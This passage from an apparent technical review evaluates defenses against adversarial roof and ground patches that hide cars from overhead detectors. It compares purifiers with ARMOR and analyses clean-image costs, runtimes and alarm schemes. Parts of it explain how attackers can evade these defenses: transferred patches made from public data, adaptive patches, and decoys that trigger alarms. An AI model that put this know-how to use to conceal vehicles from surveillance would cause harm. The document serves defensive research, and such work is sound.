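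Wang, Lau and colleagues pasted three kinds of patch onto the cars in the test images. The first, a patch of random noise, was a control for the effect of covering part of the roof. They optimized the second, the transferred patch, against the undefended detector. They optimized the third, which they call defense-aware, against ARMOR when testing ARMOR and against the fine-tuned detector when testing the purifiers.

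### How much each purifier added

The table gives the mean confidence on the cars. The last column gives AP under the transferred patch.

| Defense | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, transferred patch | AP, transferred patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuned detector, no purifier | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| SHIELD | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
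| PAD without SAM | 0.94 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| PAD with SAM | 0.96 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The right baseline for a purifier is the fine-tuned detector alone, because that detector receives the purified images. Relative to that baseline, PAD raised confidence by 0.12 and SHIELD by 0.06, while randomized smoothing lowered it by 0.05. Fine-tuning on a few hundred images of the street had already raised confidence by 0.22, more than any purifier added.

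Under the defense-aware patch, the fine-tuned detector's confidence fell to 0.14 and none of the purifiers kept it above 0.30. ARMOR's was 0.62.

### Why compression and masking did so little

With random patches on the cars, confidence stayed at roughly 0.78 to 0.90 for every defense except randomized smoothing. Wang, Lau and colleagues attribute SHIELD's good result to JPEG compression, which can weaken the fine, high-frequency detail of a random patch. They say more of the optimized patch survives because it is smoother.

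JPEG compression should remove most of a random patch's pattern but barely change a smooth one. Suppose a random patch has 200 by 160 elements and covers 25 by 20 pixels of the image, so that each pixel averages 64 elements. Uniform noise between black and white has a standard deviation of 74 gray levels, and averaging cuts this to 74/8 ≈ 9. The patch's frequency weights, apart from the one for overall brightness, are also about 9 in size. The rounding steps in the JPEG standard's example table run from 10 to 121, so most of these weights become zero. If a smooth patch's brightness instead follows half a cosine wave across an 8-by-8 block, 100 levels either side of gray, its one large weight is 566. The rounding step for that weight is about 12, so rounding changes it by at most 6, or about 1 percent.

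But the fine-tuned detector also coped with random patches without a purifier, and in this example the shrinking has already turned the random patch nearly gray before JPEG compression. SHIELD's result under random patches is therefore weak evidence that compression protects the detector.

PAD has to find a patch before it can remove it, and Wang, Lau and colleagues suggest two reasons why it often failed. The optimized patch is smooth, so it looks more like an ordinary surface, and the street contains other things that seem out of place, such as a construction site. Such objects could also raise PAD's threshold, much as a deliberate decoy could. In their example, PAD with SAM marked only one of two patches.

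SAM, which outlines the suspicious region, did not change mean confidence under the transferred patch, so PAD probably has more trouble finding the patch than tracing its edge. If confidence returns to about 0.85, the level under a harmless patch, for cars whose patch PAD removes, and stays at the fine-tuned detector's 0.36 for all others, a mean of 0.48 implies that PAD removed roughly a quarter of the patches. The 0.85 may be too high, because in the same example the detector still missed the car whose patch PAD had masked. Covering a similar area with random noise did not usually hide a car, so the mask may have missed part of the pattern or covered too much of the car.

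Wang, Lau and colleagues also tried Jedi and SAC, two other patch locators, and found results similar to PAD's, but they give no figures.

### Randomized smoothing and the size of a patch

Randomized smoothing for detectors adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the detector on each, and takes the median of the results. Unlike a diffusion purifier, it never removes the noise. It relies on the median being stable, and a theorem states how stable it is. Let the noise have standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel value, let $\rho$ be the total size of the attacker's change (the square root of the summed squared changes), and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative normal distribution. The median score on the attacked image can then be no lower than the score at the quantile

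$$\Phi(-\rho/\sigma)$$

of the noisy copies of the clean image.

If $\rho = \sigma$, this quantile is 0.16. A car that scores at least 0.8 on 84 percent of the noisy clean copies must therefore keep a median score of at least 0.8 under any attack within that limit. This guarantee is useful against faint perturbations, but patches are far too large for it. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each color value by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a total size of $0.3\sqrt{1200} \approx 10.4$. That is about 42 times a noise level of 0.25, which makes the quantile practically zero, so the theorem guarantees no more than the lowest possible score.

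In the test, even a random patch lowered confidence to 0.46 and AP to 0.72. No other defense in front of the fine-tuned detector failed this control. The detector had trained on images with simulated weather, and it may have needed the remaining detail around the patch, which the noise obscured. An operator could train the detector on noisy images to reduce this loss, but that would change the detector, and the theorem would still give no guarantee against a patch.

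### An easier test than an adaptive attack

The defense-aware patch was adaptive only against ARMOR. It targeted the detector without accounting for the purifiers, so they failed an easier test than ARMOR faced. PAD's score therefore fell from 0.48 to 0.30 or less because the attacker knew the detector better, even with no knowledge of PAD.

The comparison does not examine the purifiers' own weaknesses. Its results do not show whether an attack through SHIELD would reach 0.10 or 0.01, or whether PAD would still remove any patches.

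The transferred patch is the more informative test of everyday risk because making it requires no access to the operator's network. An attacker needs a detector trained on public data and images of the street, which could be taken from a nearby building. With this patch on the roof, mean confidence was below the usual threshold of 0.5 whichever purifier was used.

### Mean confidence and the share of cars found

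A mean below 0.5 does not imply that the detector missed every car. Wang, Lau and colleagues also report standard deviations, and these are large: 0.48 ± 0.38 for PAD without SAM and 0.42 ± 0.33 for SHIELD, both under the transferred patch. Taken as the spread over cars, they set a minimum on the share $q$ of cars with confidence above 0.5. A score $s$ of 0.5 or less satisfies $s^2 \le s/2$, and any score up to 1 satisfies $s^2 \le s/2 + 1/2$. Averaging over all cars, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $d$, gives $m^2 + d^2 \le m/2 + q/2$, or

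$$q \ge 2(m^2 + d^2) - m.$$

This is 27 percent for PAD and 15 percent for SHIELD. The same argument applied to $1-s$ shows that at least 31 percent of the cars scored below 0.5 with PAD. PAD's ASR over all the cars was therefore between about 31 and 73 percent at the usual threshold. That is a bad result for a defense, but better than the near-total failure that a mean score below the threshold might suggest.

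With ARMOR, the detector also misses some cars even though the mean scores are above 0.5. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, about 27 percent of the cars score below 0.5 under the defense-aware patch (0.62 ± 0.20) and about 7 percent do under the transferred patch (0.73 ± 0.16).

Du and colleagues had proposed a measure that would have settled the matter. Their normalized detection rate takes the share of video frames in which a patched car scores at least $\tau$ and divides it by the share in which the same car does so without a patch:

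$$\mathrm{NDR}_\tau = \frac{\Pr(\tilde s \ge \tau)}{\Pr(s \ge \tau)}.$$

They plotted it for a range of thresholds. An operator could use such a curve to see how many more cars a purifier helps the detector find at the current threshold, and how many more would be detected at a lower one.

### Why AP stayed near 1.00

The purifiers hardly seem to have failed when measured by AP. Under the transferred patch, PAD had an AP of 1.00 and SHIELD 0.94, because nearly every false box had an even lower confidence score than the patched cars.

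An operator could recover most of these cars by lowering the confidence threshold, because the defended detector's AP of 1.00 means that at some threshold it finds practically every patched car and reports almost nothing else. No threshold would help the undefended detector much, because its AP is 0.19 and many of its false boxes score higher than the cars.

That threshold is difficult to choose in advance. Under the defense-aware patch, the fine-tuned detector scores the cars at 0.14 on average, with a spread of 0.14, so the threshold would have to be very low, perhaps 0.05. The AP of 1.00 on unpatched images does not show how many false alarms there would be at that level, because false boxes that score below every real car do not affect AP. Cars in unpatched images score around 0.96, so the images could contain hundreds of false boxes scoring between 0.05 and 0.5 without lowering AP. The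 result under attack is better evidence, since it shows that few false boxes on this street score above the patched cars. But the detector was trained on this background, and a new street, or a delivery of building materials to the old one, could bring false boxes that it has not learned to suppress.

The attack reduces the highest detection score in the image. It does not try to lower AP, which depends on how detections rank against each other. If the operator used a low threshold, an attacker could try to make cars score lower than the background, or could place a second pattern on the road that the detector mistakes for a car. Many such false detections would lower precision and pressure the operator to raise the threshold again.

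Wang, Lau and colleagues' tests of ARMOR's components show how far confidence and AP can diverge. ARMOR hides the background in some of its training images and puts patches of random noise on the cars. The table gives both measures for detectors trained with different parts of the method, each attacked with a defense-aware patch.

| Training on the street images | No patch, confidence / AP | Defense-aware patch, confidence / AP |
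|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.89 / 0.98 | 0.11 / 0.27 |
| With simulated weather | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.14 / 0.95 |
| Weather and random patches | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.25 / 0.92 |
| Also a phase with hidden backgrounds | 0.81 / 0.64 | 0.59 / 0.30 |
| Full ARMOR | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.97 |

Simulated weather raised confidence only from 0.11 to 0.14, but it raised AP from 0.27 to 0.95. The phase with hidden backgrounds more than doubled confidence on the patched cars, but AP fell to 0.30 because the detector no longer recognized streets as background and reported many things that were not cars.

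Neither confidence nor AP is enough alone. Confidence better reflects what the operator sees when the system runs at a fixed threshold of 0.5, while AP is more useful for judging whether a different threshold could make the system usable again. Reporting recall and false alarms per image at two or three stated thresholds would serve both purposes without extra computation.

### ARMOR as the comparison

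ARMOR needs labeled images from the site and access to the detector's weights. It is based on the idea that a detector is easier to fool when it relies on features that have little to do with the object. ARMOR trains the detector first on ordinary images, then on images in which everything outside the labeled boxes is hidden, and finally on a mixture of the two, which removes the false alarms caused by the second phase. Random patches in the middle of each box train the network to recognize cars with something on the roof. Unlike conventional adversarial training, ARMOR does not optimize these patches against the network.

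They varied the defense-aware attack on ARMOR in five ways, one at a time:

| Attack | ARMOR's mean confidence |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 |
| Different optimizer (plain gradient descent) | 0.66 |
| Unmasked images instead of the mixture | 0.57 |
| Lower the final probability instead of the raw score | 0.57 |
| Lower the mean score instead of the highest | 0.52 |
| Start from random noise instead of the transferred patch | 0.48 |

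The most important figure for ARMOR is the 0.48 in the last row. It is still above the purifiers' best result of 0.30, but the original attack had evidently not found the strongest patch. Wang, Lau and colleagues infer from the effect of the starting point that patches made for the undefended detector transfer poorly to ARMOR. The same result shows that the search can get stuck. Combining the three or four changes that helped the attack might well bring the figure below 0.48, but they do not report such an attack.

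The study also tested patches on the ground around the car. With a transferred ground patch, detection confidence was 0.78 with ARMOR and 0.21 to 0.66 with the other defenses. The study did not include a defense-aware ground patch because making one would have taken over 600 times as much computation as making one for the roof.

The next table compares ARMOR with the fine-tuned detector in other conditions. Each cell gives mean confidence without a patch and with the transferred patch.

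| Condition | Fine-tuned detector | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Street, digital patch | 0.96 → 0.36 | 0.92 → 0.73 |
| Car park filmed by a moving drone | 0.94 → 0.55 | 0.90 → 0.73 |
| YOLOv11n, a much smaller detector | 0.66 → 0.55 | 0.68 → 0.68 |
| Street, printed patch on a real car | 0.96 → 0.38 | 0.92 → 0.75 |
| Toy cars with motion blur, printed patch | 0.95 → 0.23 | 0.65 → 0.59 |

In the drone footage, the defense-aware patch lowered the fine-tuned detector's confidence to 0.43 and ARMOR's to 0.71. The printed patch worked about as well as the digital one, even though it was less sharp and its brightness depended on the light in the scene. The reported results for printed patches include no harmless printed sheet as a control, so the effect of the pattern cannot be separated from the effect of covering the roof.

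ARMOR did worst on the blurred toy cars, where its confidence without a patch was 0.30 below the fine-tuned detector's. Wang, Lau and colleagues suspect that blur hurts ARMOR more because it relies heavily on the car's appearance, which blur alters. The toy cars, small enough to hold in one hand, were used because driving real cars fast through a confined area was too dangerous.

The tests on drone footage, on the smaller detector and with printed patches compare ARMOR only with the fine-tuned and undefended detectors. The detailed results for SHIELD, PAD and randomized smoothing come from 63 images of one street, all with digital patches. A purifier could do better elsewhere. For example, PAD might find more patches in a scene without a construction site. The car park also gave it an easier starting point, since the fine-tuned detector's mean there was above 0.5 even with the transferred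 patch.

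## What purifiers cost on clean overhead images

Almost every image an operator processes is free of attacks, so a purifier's effect on clean images can matter more than its effect on attacked ones. The overhead studies give little information about the effect on clean images. Yu and colleagues, Xue and colleagues, and Pathak and colleagues report clean accuracy only with the purifier off. Wang, Lau and colleagues ran purifiers on unpatched cars and found that mean confidence fell by at most 0.05, but they tested this on only one street.

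Even a small clean cost can outweigh a large benefit if attacks are rare. If a purifier costs $c$ points of AP on clean images and gains $b$ points on attacked ones, it raises the average only when the share $p$ of attacked images satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

In the benchmark on photographs of people, NutNet lowered the detector's score by 3.3 points on clean images and raised it by 45.8 on patched ones. It therefore raises the average score only if more than 6.7 percent of the images contain a patch. The threshold is 2.8 percent for PAD and about 0.04 percent for NAPGuard, which leaves most clean images unchanged. An operator may accept a lower average, because a vehicle that somebody has tried to hide probably matters more than a random parked car.

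### Measuring the cost

A clean test runs the same detector, with the same weights and tiles, on unattacked images with the purifier off and then on. Human labels have to serve as ground truth. If the detector's own output on unpurified images served instead, the test would count every difference as a loss, including objects that only the purified image reveals. The cost for objects in size group $s$ is

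$$\Delta_s = AP_s(f, x) - AP_s(f, g(x)).$$

Size groups matter because an overall figure can hide the loss of small objects. *UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation* (2024) describes drone footage for measuring how compression affects person detectors. It uses the MS-COCO size groups, in which a small object covers less than 32 by 32 pixels and a large one more than 96 by 96. In one of its sequences, 4 percent of the people count as small, so a purifier could erase all of them while lowering overall recall by at most 4 percentage points.

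COCO's size groups are too coarse for satellite images, where nearly every car counts as small. At 0.3 m per pixel, a car covers about 90 pixels, far below the 1,024-pixel limit for small objects. Separate results for objects under 8, 8 to 16, and 16 to 32 pixels across would be more useful, along with recall and false alarms at the operator's usual threshold.

A purifier needs a detection test even if it scores well on image quality, because it can erase an object and barely change the score. For example, a purifier might change a tile of 416 by 416 pixels only by replacing a car that covers 90 pixels with road that differs from it by 40 gray levels. The mean squared error would be 90 × 40² / 416² ≈ 0.83, which gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 49 decibels. Although it erased the car, this purifier would look nearly perfect next to DiffPure, which reached 25.5 decibels on ordinary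 photographs.

A clean loss can come from four sources, and each needs its own test:

| Source of loss | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Blurred detail | Compare edges and contrast on labeled objects before and after purification |
| Real objects masked as patches | Count how many labeled objects in clean images the mask covers |
| Deleted or invented content | Match objects in the purified image to the human labels |
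| A detector unused to purified images | Retrain the detector on purified images and test it again |

### A car in pixels and latent cells

Blur affects small objects most. For a uniform rectangle of $l$ by $w$ pixels, a Gaussian blur with standard deviation $\sigma$ leaves this share of the contrast at the center:

$$\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{l}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

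Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. The table gives the formula's values for a car of 4.5 by 1.8 m with $\sigma = 2$ pixels, and the car's size on the grid of a generator that encodes images at one eighth of their resolution.

| Meters per pixel | Car in pixels | Contrast left after blur | Car in latent cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.056 | 80 × 32 | 100% | 10 × 4 |
| 0.3 | 15 × 6 | 87% | 1.9 × 0.75 |
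| 0.5 | 9 × 3.6 | 62% | 1.1 × 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 4.5 × 1.8 | 26% | 0.6 × 0.2 |

The last column matters because many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent image, instead of its pixels. An autoencoder produces the latent image and later converts it back to pixels. According to *One-Step Diffusion Model for Image Motion-Deblurring* (2025), the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1 shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight and stores four numbers per cell, so the 192 color values in each 8×8 block of pixels become 4 numbers. The paper reports that even a sharp photograph comes back visibly distorted after passing through the autoencoder with no other processing.

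At 0.3 m per pixel, the car takes up 270 color values in the image but covers the area of only 1.4 cells, which hold fewer than six numbers. It also rarely lines up with the grid. In nearly half of all positions, it overlaps six cells and fills less than a quarter of their area, so those cells mostly encode road. The decoder can use neighboring cells to sharpen the result, but it has little information to distinguish a car from a van or a patch of shadow.

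This limit applies to purifiers that use a latent diffusion model, as DIFFender does for inpainting. DiffPure and UAD-RS avoid it because they add noise directly to the pixels. An operator who inpaints only a small region can paste the original pixels back everywhere else, which confines the damage to that region.

### Measured losses on tiny objects

The most direct evidence on small objects comes from *TOGBench* (Jeong, You and Kim, 2026), a study of image generation. The study degraded 100 scenes from AI-TOD, a collection of aerial images full of tiny objects, and ran three detectors fine-tuned on the same collection. The median object in the full 500-scene benchmark is about 12 pixels across, measured as the square root of its area. By that measure, the 15-by-6-pixel car would be 9.5 pixels across.

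Their detectability score is 100 if detectors do as well as on the original images. It combines four relative losses: objects not found, boxes in the wrong place, wrong classes and wrong sizes. With $s_1$ to $s_4$ for these losses, the score for one class is

$$D = 100\left(1 - \sqrt{\tfrac14\,(s_1^2+s_2^2+s_3^2+s_4^2)}\right).$$

If the detectors miss half of the objects they would otherwise find and nothing else changes, $D$ is 75. The overall score combines the classes in the same way.

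| Degradation | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 95.5 | 91.6 | 83.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 91.3 | 82.9 | 62.1 |
| Gaussian blur | 93.8 | 72.8 | 43.6 |
| Objects removed by inpainting | 95.5 | 78.2 | 55.3 |

Although these scores are not AP values, their formula puts an upper limit on the share of objects the detectors lost. A score of 91.6 under moderate JPEG compression means that they lost at most 17 percent, averaged over classes. Under moderate blur, the limit is 54 percent. JPEG therefore seems to harm the detection of tiny objects least among these operations, though the same severity label may not mean equally strong degradation. The noise row is relevant to randomized smoothing but not to diffusion purification, which removes the noise it adds.

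Jeong and colleagues also used a network trained on satellite images to measure how much each object's appearance differed from that of real objects. Severe inpainting raised this distance only from 0.818 to 0.858, while severe blur raised it to 0.991. Removing objects cleanly thus hardly changed the distance, although it lowered detection performance almost as much as blur did.

Two larger test sets could extend this kind of measurement to DOTA. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023) applies 19 corruptions, including noise, blur and weather, and reports a notable rise in missed and false detections. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) adds seven kinds of natural noise at five levels to DOTA tiles and compares detectors from YOLOv2 to Swin Transformer. Both test detectors on damaged images, so a researcher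 measuring a purifier's effect on clean images would need to run the detector on the undamaged tiles with and without the purifier and compare AP by object size.

### Masked, deleted and invented vehicles

A purifier that masks a real vehicle as if it were a patch can do more harm than one that blurs it slightly. In the study by Pathak and colleagues, plain gray patches covering a fifth of each vehicle's box hid about half of the vehicles from the detector. At that rate, a purifier that put masks of this size on 10 percent of the vehicles in clean images would lower recall by about 5 percent. Masks covering whole vehicles would hide nearly all of the vehicles they were applied to.

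Zheng and colleagues found in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* that PAD tends to mask large areas of background, while SAC makes smaller masks that stay closer to the patch. In a dense car park, a mask that spreads beyond a suspicious car will also cover neighboring cars.

Generative purifiers can also remove or add objects. Jeong and colleagues tested a generator based on FLUX.1, a large public image model, and gave it the class and position of every object to draw. Detectors still found 36 percent fewer of these objects than in the corresponding real images. The detectors also produced 10.1 detections per image where no object had been specified, compared with 4.7 in the real images. A purifier that adds moderate noise keeps more of the scene than this generator received, so it should make fewer such errors. An inpainting model that fills a masked region has no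 information about which vehicles belong there, so it could do worse inside the mask.

The training loss explains part of the problem. Objects covered only about 1.5 percent of the generator's latent grid, so errors on them barely affected the average. Jeong and colleagues gave those locations three times the weight, which raised detectability from 72.2 to 81.1. Generating the image at twice the resolution and shrinking it raised the score only to 75.4 and took almost five times as long. Designers of purifiers for overhead images could weight vehicles the same way, but they would need labeled boxes.

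### Retraining the detector

Purification can lower a detector's accuracy even when it destroys nothing important, because the purified images look different from the detector's training data. Chen and Lu describe a related problem with purifiers trained only to turn attacked images into clean ones. On a clean image, such a purifier may subtract a perturbation that isn't there. To estimate the effect, they took small photographs from CIFAR-10, subtracted the perturbation an attack would have added, and ran an ordinary classifier on the results. Its accuracy fell from 95.2 percent on the originals to 89.9 percent. Adding clean images to the purifier's training should reduce this error.

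Retraining the detector recovers the mismatch but not the missing information. With $f_g$ for a detector retrained on purified images, the total cost divides into two parts:

$$AP(f,x)-AP(f,g(x)) = \underbrace{AP(f,x)-AP(f_g,g(x))}_{\text{remaining loss}} + \underbrace{AP(f_g,g(x))-AP(f,g(x))}_{\text{recovered by retraining}}.$$

Suppose AP is 60 on clean images, 50 after purification and 56 after retraining, so retraining recovers 6 of the 10 lost points. A fair test also requires training the original detector for the same extra time on unpurified images, since longer training alone might account for some of the gain.

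If the purifier replaces a car with road but the label remains, retraining on the purified images teaches the detector to report cars on empty road. The designer can exclude such labels from the training set but has to keep them in the test set, or the measured loss of accuracy will leave out the deleted objects.

A detector that trains on degraded images may also get worse at reading ordinary ones, which matters if the operator sometimes switches the purifier off. Mentzer and Montanari (2024), in *Scaling Training Data with Lossy Image Compression*, measured this for compression. They trained a Mask R-CNN detector on aerial images from the iSAID collection, compressed with JPEG XL, and tested it on uncompressed ones. For small objects, one minus mAP roughly followed

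$$0.3 + n^{-0.09} + 2.7\times10^5\,L^{-1.7},$$

where $n$ is the number of training images and $L$ their average size in bytes. Lossless images took about 338,000 bytes. At 15,000 bytes, less than a twentieth of that, the last term is about 0.02, so compression cost about 2 points of mAP. At 5,000 bytes it would cost about 14. These estimates are rough because the published parameters are rounded.

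Training on moderately degraded images therefore does little harm to a detector's performance on sharp ones. In a separate test on photographs of food, Mentzer and Montanari found that a mixture of compression levels worked slightly better than a single level. A mixture of original and purified images is a sensible starting point for retraining, though the operator then has to change the detector as well as add a purifier.

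### The time to purify a scene

A satellite scene of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels covers an area 6 km wide at 0.3 m per pixel. Dividing it into tiles of 416 by 416 pixels takes 49 tiles in each direction, or 2,401 in total. The table combines this count with the times Zheng and colleagues measured on images the size of one tile.

| Purifier | Time per image | Time for the scene |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.044 s | 1.8 minutes |
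| NutNet | 0.071 s | 2.8 minutes |
| NAPGuard | 0.46 s | 18 minutes |
| Jedi | 3.4 s | 2.3 hours |
| DIFFender | about 12 s | about 8 hours |
| PAD | about 30 s | 20 hours |

DIFFender's running time comes from a reconstruction of incomplete code, so a better implementation might be faster. PAD processes each tile independently, so twenty graphics cards could finish its work in an hour, but the total computation would be the same.

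Real scenes need more tiles because a vehicle cut by the edge of a tile is harder to detect, so neighboring tiles should overlap. With an overlap of 64 pixels, the count rises to 3,249 and PAD takes 27 hours. Enlarging the image before purification to make small objects bigger takes even longer, since doubling the width and height quadruples the number of tiles.

At 25 frames per second, a drone has 40 milliseconds to run both the purifier and the detector on each frame, and NutNet alone takes 71. The small autoencoder of Pathak and colleagues adds only about 4 percent to the detector's processing time. With a slower purifier, an operator can purify only some of the frames.

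### LightPure

*LightPure* (Khalili, Bright and colleagues, 2024) introduces a faster diffusion-style purifier for cars, drones and robots. It adds noise once and removes it in a single pass through a generator, while DiffPure removes it in many small steps.

The training procedure adds noise to a clean image twice, producing a noisy image $x_1$ and then a noisier one $x_2$. The generator predicts the clean image from $x_2$. The procedure then adds noise to this prediction, and a critic network learns to distinguish the result from the real $x_1$. The generator learns to fool the critic and to keep the re-noised prediction structurally similar to $x_1$. With only one noise step, the generator learned largely to copy its input, including any attack, and robustness fell by more than half.

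LightPure takes about 200 milliseconds per image on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer, which is roughly a tenth of DiffPure's time. It has 45.6 million parameters and uses 174 MB of memory. It reduced accuracy on clean images by about 4 percent on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on a set of traffic signs.

Both tests used images of only 32 by 32 pixels. A tile of 416 by 416 pixels has the area of 169 such images, which would take about 34 seconds to purify one after another at 200 milliseconds each. Purifying the whole tile at once should be faster because small images rarely use a graphics processor fully, but these tests can't tell us the time per tile. The loss of accuracy on clean images may also be different for overhead detection, since both tests involved classifying one object that fills the frame. The method of Khalili and colleagues also requires training a new generator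 for each data set.

They chose to work on pixels because a latent model can lose the detail needed to separate an attack from the image. They put the latency of latent diffusion at about 300 milliseconds, so it would not have been faster on their device.

### Purifying only suspicious tiles

An operator can save time by running a fast alarm on every tile and purifying only those it flags. If the alarm takes $t_a$ seconds, the purifier takes $t_g$, and the alarm flags a share $q$ of $N$ tiles, the total time is

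$$N\,(t_a + q\,t_g).$$

If SAC's patch locator flags 5 percent of the tiles and PAD purifies only those, processing all 2,401 tiles takes about an hour instead of 20 hours. Unflagged tiles lose no clean accuracy. However, this may avoid less than 95 percent of the clean accuracy loss from purifying every tile, because false alarms are likely to concentrate in tiles with painted roofs, machinery and vehicles, which also contain most of the objects.

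The alarm gives the attacker another way to succeed. If it misses a share $m$ of the attacked tiles and a share $r$ of the flagged attacks survives purification, the attacker's overall success rate is

$$m + (1-m)\,r.$$

With $m = 0.2$ and $r = 0.4$, the rate is 52 percent, compared with 40 percent if the operator purifies everything with the same $r$. An adaptive attacker can optimize the patch against only the alarm and the bare detector. A slow or random purifier then offers no protection, because the attacked tile never reaches it.

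An attacker can also trigger the alarm on purpose. Putting a conspicuous decoy in each of 2,401 tiles is impractical, but a few decoys could make a drone run its purifier on every frame. If the operator limits how many tiles get purified, the purifier may skip the tile with the real target.

Random checks are harder to evade because they do not depend on the image. If the operator also purifies a new, secret random tenth of the unflagged tiles on each pass, a hidden car that stays in place for ten passes has a 65 percent chance of being checked at least once.

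If time allows, the operator can instead run the detector on both the original and the purified image and keep the boxes from either. A car that the purifier deletes still appears in the original's results, so nearly all the errors that purification adds on clean images are false alarms. An attacker then has to defeat the detector on both images to hide a vehicle. Running the detector twice doubles the detection computation, and it gives no protection against patches that create false objects, because the original image still contains the patches.
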